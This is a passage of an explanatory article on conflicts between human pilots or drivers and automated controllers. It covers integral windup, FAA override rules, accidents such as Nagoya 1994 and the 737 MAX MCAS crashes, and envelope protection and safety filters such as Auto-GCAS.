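# Conflicts between human operators and automated controllers: whose input should prevail

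## What happens when a person and a controller pull in opposite directions

An automatic controller is a device or program that adjusts a machine until some measured quantity matches a target. Autopilots hold an aircraft's altitude, cruise controls hold a car's speed, and a large factory may run thousands of smaller controllers for temperatures, pressures and flows. People work alongside most of these systems and can often act on the same machine at the same time. A conflict arises when the person and the controller push in opposite directions. An arbitration rule then determines which input takes effect and how strongly. Every such system has one, even if its designers never wrote it down. These conflicts are unusually well documented in aviation, and they have since arisen with cars that steer themselves and with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks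 in many steps.

### How an autopilot holds an altitude

Suppose a pilot turns a knob on the autopilot panel to 10,000 ft. This is the setpoint, the target value the controller tries to reach and hold. The autopilot measures the altitude and subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error, which is positive when the aircraft is too low. It uses the error to compute a command to the control surfaces on the tail. The aircraft climbs or descends, and the next measurement gives a new error. Engineers call this loop feedback.

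The most common recipe for turning an error into a command has three terms. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook on control, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97% of which used it. With e for the error and u for the command, the recipe is:

u = kp × e + ki × (e added up over time) + kd × (rate of change of e)

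The designer chooses the three constants, or gains. The kp term pushes harder the larger the error is, and the kd term responds to how the error is changing. The ki term is the integral action, which causes most of the problems described in this section.

Controllers include integral action because the kp term alone can leave a steady error. The kp term produces a command only while there is an error, so if the aircraft needs a steady nose-up command to stay level, a controller with only that term must stay below the setpoint to supply it. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the output stops 50% short of the requested change with a gain of 1 and 17% short with a gain of 5. Raising the gain further does not solve the problem, because the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8. Integral action adds up past error, so its command keeps growing until the error is zero. If the system settles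 at all, it therefore settles on the setpoint, and the designer does not need an exact model of the machine to get that result.

An error of 200 ft adds to the sum at the same rate whether a downdraught pushes the aircraft off its target or a pilot deliberately holds it there.

### Override, disengagement and a new setpoint

A pilot who wants a different altitude from the one the autopilot is holding can resolve the conflict in two ways. The pilot can turn the knob to change the setpoint, and the autopilot then works towards the new altitude. The pilot can also press the disconnect button and fly by hand, which is called disengagement.

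*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airliner makers, defines an override as a crew action "intended to prevent, oppose, or alter an operation" of an automatic function, without first disengaging that function. During an override, the pilot's command and the automatic function's command both act on the aircraft. The override may be a hard pull to avoid another aircraft, or a light, steady pressure from a pilot who means to help the autopilot through a manoeuvre or who has not noticed leaning on the controls.

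The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004) recounts a July 1996 incident on an American Airlines MD-11 that was descending to 24,000 ft on autopilot. With about 1,000 ft to go, the captain doubted that the aircraft would level off and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned a thumbwheel on the autopilot panel, but it had no effect. The captain then pulled back on the control column and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft immediately pitched up with a load of 2.3 G and kept oscillating, and four people were hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, later recommended that new autopilots be able to prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs. The FAA was already studying the problem, mainly because of a 1994 crash at Nagoya in which the crew and autopilot had worked against each other. Under the binding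 US rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), an autopilot may now not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An autopilot is holding 10,000 ft. The pilot pushes the column forward, takes the aircraft down to 9,800 ft and keeps it there for 30 seconds, with too little force to disconnect the autopilot. The integral term acts on the trim, the setting of the tail that stays in place when nobody touches the controls. It adds 0.001 degree of nose-up trim per foot-second, meaning one foot of error lasting one second. Leaving out the descent itself and the other two terms:

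200 ft × 30 s = 6,000 foot-seconds

6,000 foot-seconds × 0.001 degree = 6 degrees of nose-up trim

The pilot has to push a little harder every second to stay level. When the pilot lets go, nothing opposes the six degrees of tail trim, and the nose rises sharply. Pressing the disconnect button at that moment would not help much, because the tail stays where the autopilot left it.

If the autopilot remains engaged, the aircraft also overshoots. Level flight at 10,000 ft needs the same trim as before the episode, so the integral term has to return to its starting value, which requires an error of the opposite sign. The aircraft must accumulate at least 6,000 foot-seconds of error above its setpoint, for instance by flying 100 ft too high for a minute.

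Engineers call this effect windup, and it can occur without a human involved. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that, at 5 seconds, meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle opens fully, but the car still slows and the controller's integral term keeps growing. The car is back at its set speed by 25 seconds, but the accumulated integral term still holds the throttle wide open, so the car runs too fast and doesn't settle until about 40 seconds. The integral term builds up the same way in the aircraft, where the limit is the pilot's arm instead of the engine.

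Certified autopilots should not behave like the invented one. The FAA advises that automatic trim should not run against a pilot's override if the aircraft would then lurch when the autopilot disengages. In the check it describes, a test pilot overrides the autopilot with too little force to disconnect it and watches the trim. If force never disconnects the autopilot, the pilot holds the override for an extended period, then presses the disconnect button and sees how the aircraft responds.

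### The standard remedy

The cure is to make the integral term follow the human for as long as the human is in charge. The controller compares the command it has computed, ua, with the command that actually reaches the machine, u, and feeds the difference back:

rate of change of the integral term = ki × e + kaw × (u − ua)

When nobody interferes, the applied input u equals the controller's command ua, and the added term is zero. When a pilot holds the aircraft away from the controller's target, the difference between u and ua shifts the integral term until the controller's command nearly matches the pilot's. When the pilot lets go, the controller starts from that command. Engineers call this anti-windup when the machine's own limits cause the difference, and bumpless transfer when control passes between a person and the automation. The technique is routine. Lecture notes from KTH (2010),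 the technical university in Stockholm, present both as uses of the same tracking idea, and the industrial controller in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* has it built in.

The match is only nearly exact because the original error remains. The integral term stops changing when the two parts cancel, which leaves a gap of ki × e / kaw. In the invented example, ki × e is 0.2 degree per second, so a tracking gain kaw of 0.5 per second leaves a gap of 0.4 degree. With the plain controller, the gap had reached 6 degrees and was still growing. A larger kaw would shrink the gap further, but measurement noise would then start to disturb the integral term.

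Bumpless transfer has two limits during an override. First, in Åström and Murray's design a switch selects manual mode, and the controller always has the human's command as an input. During an override nobody has moved a switch, so the system needs some other measurement of what the person is doing. Second, bumpless transfer prevents a lurch when the pilot lets go, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The setpoint is still 10,000 ft, so the autopilot will smoothly fly the aircraft back to the altitude the pilot had just left.

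### What an arbitration rule has to settle

A complete rule therefore has to specify how the system detects a conflict, whose input prevails, how control passes, what information the human receives, and how control returns afterwards.

A controller usually detects an override by checking whether the person's input exceeds a threshold. The FAA reports that 25 pounds of force at the column has worked as the threshold on some aircraft types, with higher values for some approaches and landings. The threshold is meant to keep the autopilot from disconnecting when a pilot bumps the column while climbing into the seat. But with any threshold, a smaller push can continue for a long time without being detected, as in the worked example.

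The FAA describes several designs already in service that determine whether the pilot or the automation prevails and how control returns. They differ most in what happens after the pilot lets go of the controls.

| Design | While the pilot acts | After the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic disengagement | The autopilot switches off once the force passes the threshold | The autopilot stays off until the pilot re-engages it |
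| Supervisory override | The pilot overpowers the autopilot's motors, and the autopilot stays engaged | The autopilot resumes control in the same modes as before |
| Touch control steering | The pilot holds down a button that uncouples the motors from the controls | The autopilot resumes in the same modes, starting from the aircraft's new attitude |

The controller can also take priority over the person. The FAA accepts a design in which the autopilot climbs away from the pilot's selected altitude if an aircraft in level flight exceeds its maximum speed by more than a margin such as six knots. So the control authority of either the person or the controller, meaning how far their input can move the system, may vary with the situation.

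The federal rule limits the disturbance that disengaging the controller may cause as control passes to the crew. In normal conditions, the disturbance must be minor and easy for the crew to handle. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may be large enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

The information pilots receive is harder to regulate. The rule requires a visual and audible warning whenever the autopilot disengages, and a switch's position does not count as proof of the system's mode. The FAA adds an alert that it calls "bark before bite". An autopilot can hold the wings level against uneven ice or fuel until it has almost no control authority left, while the crew feels nothing unusual. If it then disengages, the aircraft rolls. The alert should come early enough for the pilots to have their hands on the controls.

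Warnings about disengagement do not cover an autopilot that stays on but changes what it is doing without clear notice. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) treated pilot and autopilot as two agents jointly guiding one aircraft, and searched a formal model of an autopilot for mode changes that a pilot could miss. One such change made the aircraft climb automatically when it came within 5 knots of its maximum speed. The researchers tested ten general aviation pilots in a simulator on three of the conflicts that the model had predicted. Eight pilots missed the first, which set up a possible collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the second, but three handled it wrongly. All ten also noticed the third, but only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, which shows that pilots can notice a conflict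 without understanding it. Because the researchers designed the autopilot themselves and chose its weak points for the test, the counts do not indicate how often airline crews miss or misunderstand such conflicts.

### The time budget

All of this takes time, and there may be little of it. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which a correction still works. A takeover, the passage of control from automation to a human who then controls well, spends that budget on five things, and succeeds only if their sum fits:

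noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + physical recovery ≤ time budget

The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives typical reaction times, originally from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center, for a pilot who meets another aircraft on a collision course. The pilot takes 0.1 second to see the object, 1 second to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 seconds to realise that the paths will cross, 4 seconds to choose left or right, and 0.4 second to move the muscles. The aircraft takes another 2 seconds to begin turning. The total is 12.5 seconds, of which understanding and deciding take 9. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would close about 1.5 km in that time.

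The FAA assumes much quicker pilots when it tests autopilot failures. They start to recover three seconds after recognising the failure in cruise, one second after recognising it on approach, and immediately in the last 80 feet or so before landing. Part of the difference is probably that these pilots already know the remedy, which is to overpower the autopilot or disconnect it. But these figures exclude the time taken to recognise the failure, and the FAA concedes that a slow sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time. The arbitration rule also affects the total time, since recovery takes longer against six degrees of opposing trim and pilots need longer to understand the problem when nobody saw the mode change.

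There are four main views on whose input should prevail. The first is that the human should always prevail, so a firm input from the pilot or driver ends the automation's command. The second gives priority to the automation in defined cases, such as close to a stall or when no person could react in time. The third would combine the two inputs in proportions that can shift. The fourth is that a safe system should reach a safe state or carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself if nobody steps in, so that it does not need a late human takeover.

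## The view that a human's input should end the automation's command

On this view, a pilot's firm push against an autopilot should switch it off, or at least stop it working towards its old target, so that the pilot does not have to overpower it. The aircraft should then fly as if the autopilot had never been on. The argument rests on the ways a controller can be wrong that do not show up in its own calculations, and on what continued resistance does to the machine. It does not require people to be right most of the time.

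A controller computes its command from a setpoint and measurements, any of which can be wrong. The setpoint becomes outdated when another aircraft appears on a collision course and the pilot has no time to reprogram the autopilot, which registers the pilot's avoiding action only as a growing error. A failed sensor can give a wrong measurement, which the crew can usually check against a second instrument or the view outside, but a controller wired to that sensor alone has no way to check it. Continued resistance by the autopilot is also dangerous because the automatic trim can build up against the pilot's push, as in the worked example with six degrees of nose-up trim. The example is invented, but something very similar happened at Nagoya in 1994.

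### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei with 271 people aboard, was approaching Nagoya at night in good visibility. The first officer had switched off both autopilots and was flying by hand. At about 1,070 ft he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. A go-around is an abandoned landing in which the engines go to high power and the aircraft climbs away. The times below come from the flight history in the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

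| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises, and the aircraft soon levels off above its approach path |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, in go-around mode, at about 1,040 ft |
| 31 | The stabiliser has moved from -5.3 to -12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit |
| 43 | The autopilots are off again, but the stabiliser stays at -12.3 degrees |
| 57 | The captain takes the controls at about 510 ft, 1.8 km from the runway |
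| 66 | The captain calls for a go-around, thrust rises and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds |
| 86 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 ft and its nose drops |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

Two surfaces on the tail control an A300's pitch. The pilot's column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back. The autopilot can also tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser in front of it. The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so it overpowers the elevator. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study of the accident and its lessons, the autopilot in go-around mode was commanding a climb while the first officer pushed forward to return to the approach path. His push moved the elevator nose-down, and the autopilot responded by trimming the stabiliser nose-up. For a while the two roughly cancelled, so the aircraft kept descending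 and its path showed little sign of the conflict.

In most modes, pushing the column with more than 15 kg (33 lb) of force would have disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had excluded the landing and go-around modes. In those modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator command, but no amount of force would stop the autopilot from moving the stabiliser. The first officer also tried the electric trim switch on his column, which would have relieved the load in manual flight, but the engaged autopilot blocked it.

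The flight manual described the override as protection for the pilot against abnormal autopilot behaviour. It also warned that pushing against an engaged autopilot would make the stabiliser move the opposite way, which risked a hazardous situation in those two modes. The designers had assumed that no crew would push for long with the autopilot on. A crew that did had little in the cockpit to alert them. The trim indicators were on the centre pedestal, out of view for a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in the dark. The sound that accompanied stabiliser movement when pilots used the electric trim switches did not play while the autopilot was in command.

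The autopilots disengaged 14 seconds before the captain took over, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. By then the first officer had reduced thrust and the aircraft had slowed. An anti-stall function then automatically applied full thrust, which pitched the nose up further because an A300's engines hang below the wing. The captain took the controls without knowing where the stabiliser was, and the resistance to his full forward push surprised him. When he abandoned the landing and added power, the nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 people, and seven passengers survived with serious injuries.

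The autopilot had no fault. The crew had put it into go-around mode, although neither pilot mentions engaging it on the voice recording. The captain warned the first officer twice that go-around mode was active, and also told him to correct the path downwards. The aircraft became unflyable because the first officer and the autopilot both kept acting on it. The autopilot would probably have flown a normal go-around if the first officer had let go early enough, and he could probably have landed by disconnecting it early enough.

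The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in the accident, many of which concern the crew. The pilots did not understand the mode change or the override function well enough, coordinated poorly, and changed control too late. Better training might therefore have prevented the accident, and according to the FAA's study, investigators believed a crew who understood the system would have disconnected it. A disconnect triggered by force has one advantage over training here, because the first officer was already pushing hard and would not have had to do anything new while confused.

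### Earlier incidents and an optional fix

Airbus had seen the same conflict before. The FAA describes three incidents, all of which ended without a crash.

In March 1985 an A300 on autopilot captured its selected altitude, 4,200 ft, while the crew wanted to keep descending. They pushed forward on the controls, the stabiliser moved to full nose-up, and the aircraft's pitch eventually reached 24 degrees. The crew recovered after a mode change let the automatic trim reverse. In January 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers at about 860 ft and pushed forward on the controls, much as the Nagoya first officer later did. He disconnected the autopilot himself when the stabiliser had reached 8 degrees. But when he added power, the aircraft pitched up past 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots, and he needed the manual trim wheel to recover.

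The crew of an A310 at Moscow in February 1991 meant to go around and pushed the control column forward only because they found the climb too steep. The stabiliser had reached 12 degrees nose-up by the time the autopilot neared the selected altitude and changed mode, after which the crew's push disconnected it. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled. It went through four such cycles, once reaching 11,755 ft, before the crew regained control. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. Their input did end the automation's command, but only after the trim had run, leaving them with an aircraft they could barely control. A disconnect therefore has to come early, or the trim has to stop while the pilot is pushing.

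In June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin offering operators a modification to the flight control computers, so that a push of more than 15 kg would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 ft. At Nagoya the stabiliser ran to its limit between about 1,040 and 880 ft, and the Japanese commission described the resistance to the first officer's push as strong. The modification would therefore probably have disconnected the autopilot while the stabiliser was still moving. But Airbus had labelled the bulletin "recommended", and no authority had made it compulsory. China Airlines judged that the modification could wait until the computers next needed repair.

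### What the rules require now

France ordered the modification in August 1994 and gave operators 24 months. The FAA followed in November and allowed 60 days. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted a disconnect that would work at any altitude and in any mode. The Japanese commission asked for the same disconnect, a function to stop the trim running away during a long override, and a direct warning when the stabiliser moved too far. It argued that people think less well under stress and that training can only prepare crews to a limited extent for functions they hardly ever use, which applies well beyond the A300.

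There was no general rule until 2006, when the FAA rewrote section 25.1329 of the federal regulations. The section governs autopilots, automatic thrust and the related displays on new airliner designs. Paragraph (l) bans autopilots that create a hazard when the crew overrides them. Paragraph (m) extends the ban to automatic thrust and requires that the crew be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

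An accident at Tahiti in September 1993, which the FAA also recounts, shows the need for paragraph (m). An Air France Boeing 747 began an automatic go-around at the point where its programmed approach ended. The pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued the landing. During touchdown, one lever slipped from his grip and the automatic system drove that engine to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

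Both paragraphs prohibit a hazard without requiring that the human's input prevail. A manufacturer can comply with an autopilot that stays on through an override, provided that nothing dangerous happens during the override or when the pilot lets go. The FAA made a stronger commitment by classifying an override as normal, which means that the stricter of the rule's two limits on disturbances applies. Dassault Aviation, the French aircraft maker, objected to this classification during the rulemaking, arguing that the pilot in command is responsible for operating the system properly by knowing it and following the procedures. The FAA replied that pilots do not always follow their training, and that the result of an override has to be safe whatever the pilot's reason for it.

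The FAA's guidance on the rule comes closer to giving the human priority. The FAA says that an autopilot with an automatic disconnect should disengage under a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention by one or both pilots to overpower it. The 25-pound example given earlier does not cover approaches, and the higher forces that the FAA accepts near the ground also apply to some go-arounds. Disconnecting the autopilot can therefore still take more force in go-around mode, whereas on the A300 no amount of force would disconnect it in that mode.

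A sustained push may be too light to reach the disconnect threshold. The guidance covers this case with its limit on automatic trim, which should not run against the pilot. Without that limit, a lighter push could lead to another accident like the one at Nagoya. The disconnect is still needed because a pilot would otherwise have to push against the autopilot for every correction.

The remedy is cheap by the standards of aircraft design. The FAA estimated that a force sensor on the column would cost $200,000 to develop and test for each new type, and $12,000 for every aircraft built. Makers of large airliners already met the main provisions voluntarily, so the cost fell on business jets, where the FAA had found four autopilot-related incidents in 20 years and no directly relevant accident.

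### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are the strongest evidence for the failed-sensor argument. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which automatically trims the stabiliser nose-down to make the column feel heavier. MCAS works only while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, so disconnecting the autopilot does not turn it off.

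The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft, describes the original logic. When the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degree per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. A full command therefore took:

2.5 degrees ÷ 0.27 degree per second ≈ 9 seconds

The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command and measured the new movement from the stabiliser's current position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot reverses 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time. After six rounds the stabiliser is 3 degrees nose-down, even though the pilot has responded to every command.

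Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to flight recorder data in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds once the flaps were up. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds later it moved nose-down again. Extending the flaps stopped the cycle for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few.

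The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely. Their captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and set two switches on the centre stand to "cutout", which disconnects the electric trim motor. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim out again and flew on with the hand-operated wheel. Both crews opposed MCAS successfully for a time, but only the earlier crew found the input that ended its command.

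On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, MCAS resumed trimming nose-down after the captain had countered it. Shortly after take-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS trimmed again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, which also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the system back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard.

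These flights add two requirements to the view: an override should last after the pilot releases the switch, and an off switch should leave the pilot able to undo what the automation has already done. Pilots on the 737 MAX could overrule the automation at any moment, so by a loose standard the human already prevailed. The regulation for such stability systems was little stricter. It required that pilots could initially counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal sense. The Lion Air crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times. An override that lasts only while the pilot holds the switch makes the pilot repeat the same correction until one falls short. The cutout ended the MCAS commands but also took away the quickest means of reversing them.

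The safety case for the original design also relied on pilots recognising the fault and reacting promptly, but the NTSB found that the accident crews did not respond as assumed. The FAA therefore required a redesign whose safety would not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Both sensors, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
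| After the pilot trims | Resets, then issues a new full command after 5 seconds | Pauses, then may resume with what remains of the one command |
| Number of activations | Unlimited while the reading stays high | One, until the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Limit on the stabiliser | None that took account of its current position | Stops while the column alone can still control the pitch |

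The sensor comparison would have prevented both accident sequences, since the sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees in one and 59 in the other. The other changes guard against faults that the comparison misses. The redesign still does not let the pilot's input prevail in every case. If the angle of attack is still high and rising when the pilot stops trimming, MCAS may add more nose-down trim, up to the 2.5-degree total. The certification rules require the column to feel heavier in those manoeuvres, and a brief touch on the trim switch would otherwise remove the added force halfway through. Boeing and the FAA relied on a small, bounded command that a pilot can always overcome. This departs from the strict form of the view, but it seems defensible because unlimited repetition made MCAS lethal.

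### If the push is an accident

Letting force on the controls end the automation's command creates a new risk, because people also push on controls by accident. The standard example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401. On 29 December 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 broke off a landing at Miami because a light failed to show that the nose wheel was locked down. They climbed to 2,000 ft, engaged the autopilot and tried to fix the light. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later.

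According to Code7700, a website for pilots, a force of 15 pounds on the L-1011's control wheel cancelled the autopilot's selected pitch mode, such as holding an altitude, but left the autopilot on in a basic mode that only stabilised the aircraft's attitude. A pilot could therefore have cancelled an altitude hold just by leaning on the wheel. Pilotfriend, another aviation site and a weaker source, adds that the first officer's computer needed 20 pounds. If so, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds could have left the first officer's altitude light on after the hold had ended.

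The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary, says that the NTSB blamed an unnoticed autopilot disconnection, but the board did not word it that way. The recorder shows a 100 ft dip that would fit a bump, sixteen seconds after the captain told the second officer to go below and check the wheel. But a nose-up input stopped that loss, and the accident followed almost five minutes later. A bump could plausibly explain how the altitude hold came off, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

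The events that followed are better documented. Ninety-four seconds before impact, a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 ft from its selected altitude. No one in the cockpit commented on it. A controller at Miami saw a reading of 900 ft on his radar and asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude because brief false readings were common. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said they had done something to the altitude.

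Current guidance answers part of this objection. The force threshold screens out gentle bumps, and the FAA wants the warning after a real disconnection to sound until a pilot silences it or re-engages the autopilot, rather than for half a second. The guidance is weaker on changes of mode that leave the autopilot on, as on the L-1011. The FAA asks for a clear display and, where missing the change would be dangerous, an alert, but it acknowledges from experience that the display alone may not get a busy crew's attention. A designer who lets force cancel a mode should therefore make it disconnect the whole autopilot and sound a loud warning. Raising the threshold instead would reduce accidental changes, but it would also let a pilot push harder against the autopilot without disconnecting it.

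### If the disconnection upsets the aircraft

Forcing an autopilot off can be dangerous even when the pilot means to do it. On 8 June 1997 Japan Airlines flight 706, an MD-11, pitched up and down violently on its way to Nagoya. A flight attendant was thrown against the ceiling, fell into a coma and later died. The *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report* separately analyses the rapid rise in airspeed, the first pitch-up, the autopilot's disconnection and the oscillation that followed, and these distinctions matter for judging the objection.

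According to the official finding, the captain caused the first movement by overriding the autopilot when he pulled on the control column to hold back the rising airspeed, which disrupted the autopilot and brought the nose up sharply. The finding also attributes the later swings to him, because he pushed and pulled repeatedly as he tried to recover. In *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014), ALPA Japan, the country's airline pilots' union, calls both findings serious misconceptions from a technical viewpoint. It stresses that "override" implies an intentional force, and denies that the captain overrode the autopilot. People who cite the case as an example of a forced disconnect therefore make it look more settled than it is.

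If the official finding is right, the event resembles the American Airlines MD-11 upset of eleven months earlier, which also began with a captain pulling against an engaged autopilot. Two such events on one type suggest that the design contributed, and the remedy is to change how the autopilot disengages. The 2006 rule takes this approach. It treats an override as normal, so a disconnection caused by one must produce no more than a minor disturbance. The FAA also accepts an alert and a crew procedure as a possible way of limiting the effect. This is a weaker safeguard than matching the autopilot's command to the pilot's before it disengages, because it again relies on the crew following a procedure while pulling on the controls.

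Keeping the autopilot engaged would not remove the problem. At Nagoya, the autopilot stayed on while the pilot pushed the control column, and the opposing force it built up through the stabiliser was far larger than any jolt from an early disconnection would have been. Disconnection becomes more dangerous as the mismatch between the pilot's and the autopilot's inputs grows, which favours disconnecting early.

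The official account of the later swings on flight 706 is harder to reconcile with this view. It says the captain's own corrections kept the aircraft pitching after the autopilot was off and he had sole command. Disconnect logic can't help when the human's input is the hazard. Airbus's envelope protection is designed to address that problem by limiting what a pilot's input can do.

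## The view that the automation should prevail at safety limits and when time is short

Envelope protection is a set of automatic limits that keep an aircraft from stalling, overspeeding or exceeding set attitudes and loads. At those limits, the automation's command takes effect whatever the pilot does with the stick, which reverses the arbitration rule of the previous section. Even if computers don't fly better than people in general, one can support this because some hazards leave people too little time to respond, and an airliner pilot almost never has a good reason to cross certain limits.

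Operators may have only seconds to act. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) loses 100 metres of height every second. The FAA's typical sequence for avoiding another aircraft takes 12.5 seconds, and a pilot who has fainted cannot respond at all. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), an airline pilot whose engine fails late in the take-off run has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop.

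Limits also help pilots who do respond. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead wants to climb as steeply as possible, but pulling too hard stalls the wing and the aircraft drops. With the limits in place, the pilot can pull the stick fully back and get close to the most lift the wing can give, without having to feel for the best angle in an emergency.

Automation can also complete an action that a pilot has begun. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as they heard a ground warning, but the aircraft hit the terrain. They had left the speed brakes, wing panels that add drag, extended after using them during the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. This is a mild form of priority, since the automation would have acted on the crew's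 latest intention.

### Hard limits and soft limits

On an Airbus A330, flight computers read the pilot's sidestick and send electrical commands to the control surfaces. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes three sets of rules for converting stick inputs into commands. In "normal law", the computers move the surfaces to keep the aircraft within its limits. After certain failures they switch to "alternate law", which drops some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack. After further failures they switch to "direct law", in which there are no protections and the surfaces move in proportion to the stick.

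These are hard limits. The pilot feels nothing unusual on reaching one, because the sidestick moves to its stop against the same springs, but the aircraft stops responding to the extra movement. Boeing built soft limits into its 777 and 787. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

| | Airbus hard limit, normal law | Boeing soft limit |
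|---|---|---|
| Steep bank | Full sideways stick holds 67 degrees, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 when the pilot lets go | The wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further |
| Low speed | Full back stick holds the wing just below its stalling angle | The column gets heavier and trimming stops relieving the force, but the pilot can still stall the wing |
| Load in a pull-up | The computers stop at about 2.5 G with the flaps up | The pilot can exceed the design load |

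The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on which mistake worries the designer more. A hard limit stops a panicked or confused pilot from exceeding it, but it also stops a pilot who would accept damage to the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground. A pilot can override a soft limit, so it protects only those who heed its warning.

### The safety filter

Control engineers have a general form for this kind of rule, called a safety filter. It leaves the human's input alone while that input is safe, and otherwise applies the nearest safe one:

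u* = the available input u that minimises ‖u − uₕ‖², subject to f(x, u) ∈ S

The human's input is uₕ, u is any input the machine can carry out, and u* is the one the filter applies. The term ‖u − uₕ‖² is the squared distance between a candidate input and the human's. The state x contains the relevant measurements, such as position, speed and attitude. The model f predicts the next state from the present state and the input. The safe set S contains the states the system may occupy, and ∈ means "is in".

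The designer cannot just let S be every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not crashed, but no input will save it. Every state in S must therefore have at least one available input that keeps the system in S. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is:

20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres

When the wall is 40 metres away, the driver can still accelerate briefly, so the filter does nothing. At 25 metres, only full braking will keep the car in S, so the filter brakes fully even if the driver is pressing the accelerator.

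A good safety filter is attractive mainly because it interferes rarely and late. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on its estimate of the state x, its model of the dynamics f and its definition of the safe set S, and the formula doesn't account for a human who can see that one of them is wrong.

### Auto-GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) applies this idea to fighters. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA to prevent such crashes.

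The system carries a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 G. It compares that path with the ground ahead, adding a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position. The system does nothing until the predicted path is about to stop clearing the ground, and then it flies the escape manoeuvre. In the filter's terms, S contains the states from which this one manoeuvre still works.

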